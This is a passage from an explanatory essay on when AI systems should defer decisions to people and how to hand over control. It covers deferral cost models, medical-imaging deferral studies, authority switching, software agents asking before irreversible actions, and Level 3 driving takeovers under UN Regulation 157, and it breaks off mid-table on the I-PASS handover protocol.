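max η(x) ≤ 1 − c

Here max η(x) is the probability that the system's most likely answer is right. Answering has an expected loss of one minus that probability and refusing has a loss of *c*, so the rule selects the option with the lower loss. With *c* = 0.11, the system answers only when the probability is above 89%.

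A fixed *c* makes sense if every refused case goes to something equally reliable, such as a good laboratory test, but people are better at some cases than at others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that detects melanoma but often misses a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass possible cases of that type to a doctor. If the doctor misses it even more often, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. They call their alternative "learning to defer" and prove that it is equivalent to the older approach when the person's loss is the same on every case.

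The aim is to minimise the machine's expected loss on the cases it keeps, plus the person's expected loss and the cost of the handoff on the cases it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a formula for this. With the handoff cost written separately, it is

E[ (1 − r(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(m, y) + c(x)) ]

where *x* is the case, *y* the right answer, *h(x)* the machine's answer and *m* the person's. The loss from an answer is ℓ, and *c(x)* is the cost of the handoff. The rule *r(x)* equals 1 if the machine passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it, and E means the average over all cases. The total is smallest when each case goes to whichever side has the lower expected cost.

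Suppose a wrong decision on a loan file costs 100. For one kind of file, the model errs with probability 0.12, while an officer errs with probability 0.08 and spends time worth 3.

Keep the file: 100 × 0.12 = 12

Pass it on: 100 × 0.08 + 3 = 11

The lender should pass these files on to the officer. But if she receives only the score, without the applicant's note about a disputed payment, her error probability rises to 0.10. Passing a file on then costs 13, so the model should decide. Whether to hand off a decision can therefore depend on how well the handoff is carried out.

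The two options cost the same when the officer's error probability is 0.09, only one percentage point above the original figure. The lender would need about 2,800 files of this kind with known correct answers to measure her error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

In this example, Chow's rule with a fixed refusal cost of 11 gives the right answer for the original files. It gives the wrong answer when the officer's error rate differs between kinds of file, as with the second and third kinds below.

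| Kind of file | Model errs | Officer errs | Cost to keep | Cost to pass on | Chow's rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed payment | 0.12 | 0.08 | 12 | 11 | Pass on | Pass on |
| Irregular income | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20 | 28 | Pass on | Keep |
| Records from abroad | 0.09 | 0.02 | 9 | 5 | Keep | Pass on |

The same comparison works with several people. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert charges a known fee, and the best rule picks the expert with the lowest expected total of error cost and fee. Suppose the lender also employs a specialist who errs on only 4% of the disputed files but whose time costs 8. Sending her a file costs 12 in total, compared with 11 for the ordinary officer, so the officer is still the best choice. If an error cost 200, the totals would be 24 for the model, 19 for the officer and 16 for the specialist,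 so the file would go to the specialist.

### Training the model and the rule together

A lender can waste the officer's strengths if it trains its model first, estimates separately how often the officer is right, and then compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag show this with an example in which the data contain two groups of cases and the model can only separate right answers from wrong ones with a straight line. The larger group needs a complicated boundary or extra information, but the expert gets it right every time. A model trained on all the cases fits a compromise and may do badly on both groups. Training the model together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

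Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. In training, the model minimises

−log p(y) − [m = y] · log p(defer)

where *p* is the weight it puts on each option, and [m = y] is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. The model therefore always gains by putting weight on the right answer, and also gains by putting weight on deferral when the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule.

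Suppose that, for one file, approval is right with probability 0.88 and the officer is right with probability 0.92. The weights are then 0.88 ÷ 1.92 = 0.46 for approval, 0.06 for refusal and 0.92 ÷ 1.92 = 0.48 for deferral. The model defers because deferral has the largest weight. This basic version doesn't account for the officer's time, but a more general form of the loss can.

If the expert is ill or overworked, the lender cannot simply switch deferral off, because the specialised model has learned to leave the larger group to her and may be nearly useless on it. A model trained on all the cases would make a better substitute, even though it contributes less when the expert is available.

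Most of the early evidence for these methods comes from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, while Mozannar and Sontag used both synthetic experts and real people's answers on standard datasets. Medical imaging provides harder tests of these methods.

### Retrospective tests in medical imaging

A hospital usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software it buys. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents CoDoC, a system that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses only its confidence score. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better. Because a hospital may have few past cancers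 to learn from, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The hospital can choose how to balance missed cancers against false alarms.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle a disagreement. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

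| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The improvement in specificity was statistically significant, while sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%. The saving in readings was two-thirds.

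However, Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC retrospectively, using readers' decisions from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself describes the settings as hypothetical. Those readers had examined every mammogram in the usual way, and fewer than 2% of the women had cancer. A radiologist working with CoDoC would see only about a third of the mammograms, selected because the model was less reliable on them, and might read them differently.

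In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) used wildlife conservation data and varied whether people knew that the AI had deferred a case and whether they saw its prediction. People judged significantly more accurately when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction. A deferral notice may encourage people to look more carefully, while an unreliable prediction may lead them to a wrong answer. The officer's 0.08 in the loan example can therefore change with the message that accompanies the file.

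Deferral also depends on the person and the machine making different mistakes. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

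In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems but not the two strongest. To check whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a rule on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule hardly improved on the two systems, because their scores did not identify enough cases in which the radiologists would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it buys a deferral system.

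Overall results can also hide a group for whom deferral does not help. Among women over 70 in the UK data, the diagnostic model gave more false alarms than the human reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms, even without age as an input, but its specificity for them was still no better than the reader's.

### A randomised trial with one reader or two

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, tested more cautious routing on real patients. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, it involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For about 53,000 of them, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The other women had standard double reading.

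The software's score determined how much attention radiologists gave each mammogram. A radiologist examined every one, even those with a score of 1, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. This limited the saving to about half the work, since each mammogram still needed at least one reading instead of the usual two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a saving of 44% and a 29% rise in the number of cancers detected. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the extra detections did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

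*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues define an interval cancer as one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to detect it. The number of interval cancers matters because a programme can detect more cancers just by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Fewer interval cancers would suggest that it was also finding dangerous ones earlier.

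The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, and AusDoc reports larger reductions for big tumours and some of the more aggressive types. But this was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to check that the new method was not much worse. Despite its headline, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* calls the two groups' numbers of interval cancers "comparable". The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the new routing did not cause many more missed cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevented any.

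MASAI used a fixed threshold and did not estimate how well a radiologist would read a particular mammogram, so in this respect it was closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer. The simple rule could work well because a trained reader read every mammogram, and an error in the score meant at most that a woman's mammogram was read once instead of twice. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial's results don't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks. Nor do they show that a hospital could safely leave most mammograms to software alone, as CoDoC would.

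### Control that passes back and forth

Control of a drone or a car can pass between person and machine several times in one journey, whereas a loan file usually changes hands once. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a machine that works alone while a person watches and can override it. The person may not step in when she should, so the best decision depends on how likely she is to step in.

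Let *D* be the future loss that the team would avoid if the person were in control. The attention and effort she spends taking over count as a loss *h*, and a handoff requested by the machine adds a further loss *a*. Let *p* be the probability that she steps in without a request. The options compare as follows.

| Option while the machine is in control | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 |
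| Rely on the person to override it | pD − h |
| Have the machine request a handoff | D − h − a |

Relying on an override is better than doing nothing only if *D* is greater than h/p. If the person steps in half the time, the benefit of her control must be twice as large as it would have to be if she always did. An override can be the best of the three options only if *p* is at least

p* = h / (h + a)

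In the paper's main simulation, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so p* is 0.6. Suppose the costs are fixed amounts. If *p* is 0.7, the team should rely on an override when *D* is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the machine should request a handoff when *D* is higher. If *p* is only 0.3, an override is never the best option, and the machine should request a handoff when *D* exceeds 0.5. The machine should request a handoff at a lower *D* when the person is less likely to step in unprompted. These thresholds follow from the paper's table of costs. At low values of *p*, the paper's formal theorem would have the machine request a handoff at even lower values of *D*, where the same costs favour leaving it in control.

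Banik and Hovakimyan tested their policy on a simulated drone descending to a set height. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5 with their policy, 43.2 with the simulated human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. Their policy therefore reduced the cost by 6% and 11% respectively, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simple rule that gave control to the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had an average cost of 55.3, higher than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout. This rule switched control 0.92 times per run, compared with 1.8 for the new policy, so too much switching cannot fully explain its higher cost, and the timing of the switches must matter too.

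The simulated human was a second control program with preset values of *p*. Each run lasted three seconds, which is hardly enough time for a real person to take control and give it back. A driver in a Level 3 car may need longer than that for a single takeover. The result supports counting the cost of a switch and the chance of an override, but it gives little indication of how much real teams would save.

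Measuring *p* is also difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating it from how often the person has overridden the machine when she had the chance. But a person who never intervenes may be asleep, or may be watching closely and seeing nothing wrong. To tell which, an operator would need to look at moments when intervention was clearly necessary, which should be rare, or stage such moments in a simulator.

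### When a software agent should ask

Software agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, may have to choose between acting and asking many times an hour. The same comparison of losses applies. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of having misunderstood a request to tidy a folder, and asking a question counts as a loss of 2 for the time it takes the user. If the agent only moves files, undoing a mistake counts as a loss of 5, so acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.2. If it deletes them permanently, a mistake counts as a loss of 500, and the expected loss is 20. The agent should move files without asking, but ask before it deletes them.

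This assumes that the user reads the question. If she approves four requests in five without looking, asking prevents only a fifth of the expected loss from deletion. That fifth is 4, which still justifies the interruption. If she approves 19 in 20 without looking, asking prevents a loss of only 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from interrupting her. Asking is then no longer worthwhile, even though the deletion is as risky as before. A designer could make deletion reversible, or cut the trivial questions so that users have more reason to read the serious ones.

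Field data suggest that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report on the use of its programming agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

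A plausible explanation is that experienced users move from approving to supervising, and step in when they see something go wrong. They may also give the agent harder work, which would need more correction, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before becoming experienced. The figures come from the company that sells the product. They include the number of questions and interruptions, but not how many were necessary or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

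The authority-switching model gives some reason for caution about this change, because a user who no longer approves individual actions may have left the room. An agent that cannot tell whether anyone is watching should assume a low *p* and ask before any step that is hard to reverse.

### Error rates and confidence scores

All these rules depend on knowing how often each side makes mistakes, which a lender cannot measure directly for refused applicants. Deferral makes the problem worse because once the model decides a certain kind of file, officers stop deciding those files, and the lender no longer learns whether the officers have become better or worse at it.

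Staff differences and turnover are less of a problem. Madras and colleagues argue that data from many decision-makers may be enough, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Results from CoDoC provide some support for this. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to readers whose decisions it had not learned from, the combination improved on each reader's sensitivity, specificity or both.

A model's stated confidence is also often wrong. Suppose the loan model is right on 88% of the disputed files but reports 95% confidence. The lender would calculate that letting the model decide a file costs 5 on average, when it really costs 12, and would leave the model some files that should go to the officer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as almost all systems do. *Multiple Reject Thresholds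 for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes one remedy, setting a different threshold for each possible answer. If a model is overconfident mainly when it recommends approval, the lender could require a higher score for approvals than for refusals.

CoDoC learns from past cases how often the model was right at each score, regardless of what the score is supposed to mean. This works only while new cases resemble the old ones. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested a model at an American screening centre whose patients it had not learned from, its accuracy fell. After they retuned the deferral rule on local cases, the model and radiologists together still did better than either alone, so a hospital should expect to retune the rule on its own patients.

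Better estimates of uncertainty can also save people a lot of work. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two ways of deferring chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. Both reached the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but the version that accounted for uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the other.

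### Limited time and fading skills

The basic rule assumes that a person is free whenever a case arrives. If too many files qualify, they wait in a queue, and the real cost of the officer's time rises above 3. The lender can then rank files by how much the officer would save on each. Before counting her time, she saves 4 on a file with a disputed payment (12 − 8) and 7 on a file with records from abroad (9 − 2). If she can handle only some of them, she should take the files with foreign records first. On a busy day, when her time on an extra file effectively costs 5, the files with disputed payments should stay with the model.

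This ranking can be unfair to applicants, because a person with a disputed payment might get a human decision on a quiet day and an automated one on a busy day. A lender could instead hire enough officers for the busy days, or let applicants wait for an officer.

Deferral also changes the officer's work. Suppose that 80 files in every 100 are easy and 20 are hard, with these error rates:

| Files | Model errs | Officer errs | Cost to keep | Cost to pass on |
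|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | 7.5% | 5% | 7.5 | 8 |
| 20 hard | 30% | 20% | 30 | 23 |
| All 100 | 12% | 8% | 12 | 11 |

The last row contains the averages from the first loan example. Going by these averages alone, the model would pass every file to the officer, at an average cost of 11. If the model keeps the easy files and passes on only the hard ones, the average cost falls to 10.6.

The officer's own error rate now rises from 8% to 20%, even though she is as good as before. A manager who does not know how the system selects the officer's files might conclude that she has become careless, or that the model should take over the rest of her work.

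Her skill may also change, although Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as fixed and the other deferral methods use past decisions as a guide to future ones. Someone who never sees an ordinary file may lose her sense of what one looks like, and hard files in quick succession are tiring. In this example, there is no longer a case for passing hard files on if her error rate on them rises from 20% to 27%. New officers would also have to learn on the hardest cases.

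The lender could send the officer a random selection of easy files along with the hard ones. Each easy file she decides costs 0.5 more than leaving it to the model, so ten a day would add 5, much less than the cost of a single error. She would keep practising on ordinary cases, and the lender would have recent figures for both her and the model on the same kind of file. The lender would probably have to hide which files were easy, since people judge a case differently when they know a system has deferred it.

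## How to hand control to a person safely

Even when a deferral rule sends the right case to a person, the decision can still go wrong. The case may reach her too late, without the facts she needs, or without her realising that she is now responsible for it. Automated driving is the hardest everyday test of a handoff, because a driver at motorway speed cannot make up for a poor one by taking more time, as a loan officer often can. It is also the test researchers have studied most.

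### The seven steps

Suppose a Level 3 car approaches roadworks that it cannot drive through while its driver is watching a film. A complete handoff has these steps:

| Step | In the car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the limit | The system recognises the roadworks | It takes the closed lane for a clear one, so no request comes |
| 2. Alert | A light and a sound interrupt the film | The driver thinks the sound is part of the film |
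| 3. Convey the situation | A message tells her that the right lane is closed | She knows that she must drive, but not why |
| 4. Confirm acceptance | The car checks her hands and eyes | She holds the wheel but is still looking at the screen |
| 5. Transfer authority | The system switches off and shows that it has done so | Each side believes the other is steering |
| 6. Watch the new controller | Emergency braking stays on while she settles in | She steers towards a van she has not seen |
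| 7. Fall back | If she does not respond, the car stops | It stops in a lane with fast traffic behind it |

If nobody takes over, the seventh step replaces the three before it. The later steps all depend on the first, since no alert can help if the system does not detect that it has reached its limit. The order also matters. On Air France 447, the pilots received control before they had a clear indication of why.

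ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers the transfer of control for AI in general. Its topics include whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes and what resources that takes, and how to react to uncertainty during the transfer. Because it applies to many kinds of system, designers still have to work out how long a particular handoff needs.

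### Why a supervisor is poorly prepared to act

Having a person watch the machine often fails to keep her ready to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the machine and step in when it cannot cope. But even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

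Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice, and operators usually have to step in when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. They also know less about the current state of the plant than if they had been running it themselves. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Automation can also compensate for a growing fault, so that the operator takes over only when the fault has become too large for the automation to handle. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

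Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness help show what the operator is missing. A driver who looks up from her film has to perceive a van behind her in the left lane, understand that it is closing fast, and anticipate that the gap will be gone by the time she reaches the cones. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) cites work by Endsley and Kiris suggesting that people who only monitor may still notice the basic facts but understand them less well. A supervisor might therefore see every vehicle around her and still misjudge which one is dangerous.

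Avetisyan and colleagues also use Merat and colleagues' distinction between drivers who are in the loop (steering and monitoring), on the loop (only monitoring) and out of the loop (doing neither). Level 2 driving keeps people on the loop for hours, and Bainbridge's argument suggests they will monitor badly. Level 3 lets them stop monitoring, which is a more realistic demand on human attention, but they may start a takeover with almost no awareness of the road.

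### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 driving on motorways. It first came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The version in force from January 2023 gives the driver a fixed minimum time to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. The table shows how far a car travels in that time at the maximum speed of 130 km/h.

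| Time since the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car gives a visual signal, plus a sound or vibration | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 s | The car comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

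A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres a second, so it travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The regulation requires manufacturers to aim for braking no harder than that rate, except in brief jolts or severe failures.

A driver who has not responded to a takeover request after ten seconds is not necessarily about to crash. If an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the event.

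Drivers have much less time to take over when a hazard is unexpected. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 250 metres ahead. The regulation treats a collision as imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent it, which at that speed happens about 130 metres from a stationary object. If the car kept its speed, it would reach that point in 3.3 seconds, before the warning had to become stronger. The car itself must brake or swerve, and if the driver tries to switch off automated driving, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

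The rules therefore rely on the system, rather than the driver, to handle sudden hazards. While active, it must manage every situation, including failures. This partly answers the usual objection to Level 3, that nobody can look up from a book and avoid a crash in three seconds, but only for hazards the car detects. The regulation also covers severe failures, after which the system may no longer meet all the requirements. It can then begin stopping the car immediately, but must still try to make a safe transfer possible.

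The car also has to keep checking that the driver could respond. It must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds of sign that she is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the past 30 seconds. It then warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. If the manufacturer starts the stopping manoeuvre as early as the rules allow, a driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop.

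If the driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the steering wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that she is attentive. To confirm this, it needs to detect just one of three signs: she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the mirrors, or her head movements are directed mainly at the driving task. A driver who stares straight ahead therefore meets this requirement even if she has not noticed a van beside her.

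When nobody responds, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. Cars approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, for example to get to the hard shoulder. A car that cannot reach a better place stops in its own lane.

Even this fallback would be wrong for some machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that act in the physical world, notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Designers have to choose a fallback for each task, and where no safe one exists, the machine should keep control for as long as it can while a person gets ready to take over.

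### The newer UN rules and the cars on sale

A second UN regulation, on automated driving systems in general, is close to final adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and under a 1958 treaty it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. With the 62 parties counted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, blocking it would take 13 objections. That looks unlikely because the June vote was unanimous, and officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China backed identical rules under a separate agreement.

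The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, they put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. They also cover cars that never ask anyone inside to take over. A proposal in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) separates these from features that may need a "fallback user". Under the proposal, both would aim to stop in a safe and legal place when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

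Removing the handoff avoids the problem of an unprepared driver, but the machine must then deal with everything a driver might have handled. Companies are adopting this approach quickly. CTV News cites an estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles.

Level 3 cars remain hard to buy after BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreated from them. Approval under Regulation 157 does not automatically settle a car's status in every country. Britain, for example, keeps its own list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, officials decide case by case whether to list a car and look for evidence that it can follow British traffic rules. Regulation 157 may also change again, since the Council of the EU listed it among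 the regulations up for amendment in June 2026.

### How long a takeover takes

Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, although averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the request to take over included a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

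Takeover time usually ends when the driver brakes, steers or switches off the automation, and she can do any of these before she understands the traffic. A driver who takes over three seconds into a ten-second warning may therefore not have seven seconds to spare. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) cites gaze studies suggesting that drivers need more time after taking control to perceive everything relevant. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in work by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 20 to 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle fully.

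On these figures, a driver may take over the steering after three seconds but not be fully able to steer until at least 20 seconds have passed. At 130 km/h, the car would travel at least 600 metres between those two points.

A driver can take over quickly without understanding the situation, so measuring that understanding takes a different method from timing the takeover. Avetisyan and colleagues used a method of Endsley's, in which they froze the simulation and asked people what was in front of the car, why it needed attention and what might happen next.

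Drivers who react quickly can still drive poorly. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those with seven but drove worse afterwards. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra second of warning delays the reaction by only 0.27 seconds on average. If that holds over a wider range, another five seconds of warning would make drivers react 1.35 seconds later and leave them 3.65 more seconds to look around and manoeuvre.

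Average takeover times are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and de Winter's team found that the times varied more where the average was longer. Laboratory results are probably too optimistic. Pakdamanian and colleagues interrupted people many times in one visit, each time after about three and a half minutes of reading, gaming, talking or watching a film. A driver who has not been asked to take over for three months would be less ready.

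### What to say at the moment of takeover

Koo and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known experiment on messages from automated cars, in which control passed from the driver to the car. As Avetisyan and colleagues describe it, the car gave the driver a message before it took control and braked to avoid an obstacle. A "how" message described the action, such as braking, and a "why" message gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. Drivers who received only the "how" message performed worse because they tried to take back control without understanding what the car was doing. Those who received both messages drove most safely but had the highest mental workload.

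The experiment supports giving a reason, but not necessarily at the same moment as a takeover request. In a study by Walch and colleagues, drivers took significantly longer to grab the wheel when an explanation accompanied the request. But they could respond without understanding the situation, so the study measured the delay and hardly tested whether the explanation helped.

Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) gave people a choice that did depend on understanding. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, they showed 400 people videos of a drone getting into difficulty, for instance in strong wind at high altitude. After a ten-second take-over request, people had seven seconds to choose one of six actions. One group heard only beeps. A second also saw the relevant readings highlighted, and three more groups got versions that added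 a spoken reason.

The table gives the share of correct choices for beeps, for highlighting, and for highlighting with a reason in full sentences. The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming a similar number of answers for each scenario.

| Scenarios | Beeps only | Highlighting | Highlighting and spoken reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 49% | 51% | 57% |
| The 13 in the main analysis | 49% | 57% | 68% |
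| The seven left out | 49% | 41% | 38% |

The spoken reason helped significantly in the 13 scenarios, but Gundappa and colleagues chose these after looking at the results. In five of the seven they left out, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera, an obstacle lay ahead and landing was impossible. Many people chose to land anyway. The message had told them about the damage, but only an unhighlighted icon showed that they could not land there.

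The researchers excluded these scenarios because people had noticed the problem and then reacted wrongly. That makes sense for a study of attention, but a drone operator also has to respond correctly. The calculated figures suggest that an accurate explanation of what is wrong can make a bad response more tempting. The figures are rough, though, and the paper gives an identical score for beeps in all 20 scenarios and in the remaining 13, which may be a copying error. A safer message would include the fact that rules out the obvious mistake, such as "propeller damaged, no landing here".

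Shortening the sentences to fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" saved about a second of speech but did not speed up decisions. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower. The participants had nothing else to do while they watched, so the results may differ for someone absorbed in another task.

A simulator experiment from August 2026 distinguishes fast reactions from good driving. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) had 40 people approach roadworks at 60 mph (97 km/h) and move into whichever neighbouring lane was safer. Some takeover signals were plain alerts. Others gave an instruction, such as an arrow pointing to the safer lane, or information, such as a picture of a car approaching on one side. Each signal was an image, a seat vibration or both.

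People reacted fastest when the image and vibration came together. With that combination, plain alerts led to the quickest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres, while information about the approaching car led to the smoothest. Drivers with a plain alert may have acted first and then looked for a free lane. Half the participants wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise, which made no significant difference, so a request can work without sound. But Chu and colleagues have yet to test people with hearing loss. Their participants had also practised the task and then met 18 sets of roadworks in one session.

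More explanation can also improve how people feel about a car, but that doesn't show they would drive it better. In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, 340 people watched videos of automated driving with different explanations and never had to take over. Trust and mental workload were both highest when the explanation covered what the car had detected and what that meant.

Explanations meant to help people understand the system can wait until after the event. Körber and colleagues (2018) told drivers the reason for a takeover request after they had completed the takeover. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, trust and acceptance did not fall, and the drivers understood the system's behaviour better. An explanation given afterwards cannot help with the takeover it describes, but it does not take up the driver's time during the takeover, when time is short.

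### Before, during and after the transfer

These results suggest giving the driver information in stages. An early notice can give the reason while the driver still has time to take it in, the request to take over can be short, and a fuller explanation can follow.

Some direct evidence supports early notices. In a study by van der Heiden and colleagues, a sound 20 seconds before the takeover request led drivers to stop their other task sooner and look at the road more. Participants in a study by Wiehr and colleagues generally preferred to hear the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and get the request 15 seconds before it.

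Pakdamanian and colleagues matched the early notice to what the driver was doing. About 40 seconds before the request to take over, drivers playing a phone game got a text message, those watching a film felt a vibration, those reading heard speech, and those in conversation saw a warning on the windscreen. They took over more safely and were more aware of the situation than when every notice was spoken. The study had usable data from only 19 participants and no condition without early notices, so it supports matching the channel to the activity but does not show how much the notice itself helped.

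For the roadworks at 130 km/h, the takeover request has to come at least 524 metres ahead. A notice 40 seconds earlier would come another 1,444 metres before that, or nearly 2 km from the roadworks. The sequence might then be:

- **Before (from 2 km):** The car announces that the right lane is closed ahead and that the driver will need to take over. She can put down her tablet and look around, and still has time for a short question.
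- **During (from 524 m or earlier):** A light, a sound and a vibration accompany one urgent fact, such as "van on your left". The car keeps driving until she has accepted control.
- **After:** Emergency braking stays on, and the car points out anything important that she does not seem to have seen. Once the road is clear, she can ask why it could not continue.

Sester and colleagues propose that the car should act like a friendly co-driver who points out relevant objects and indicates what to do about them. They present a research plan without results, and no experiment described here tested the whole sequence. The earlier a car gives notice of a problem, the more often the problem will turn out not to need a driver. An unnecessary gentle notice wastes less attention than an unnecessary full takeover request, but people may still learn to ignore such notices.

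The driver cannot prepare early in this way for the fallen load at 250 metres. She can rely only on the car and on what she learned before the journey.

### What carries over from clinicians

Hospital staff hand over responsibility for patients at every change of shift. The I-PASS protocol divides the handover conversation into five parts, whose initials form its name. An AI system could follow the same order when it passes a loan file to an officer.

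| Part | At a change of shift | For a disputed loan file |
|---|---|---|
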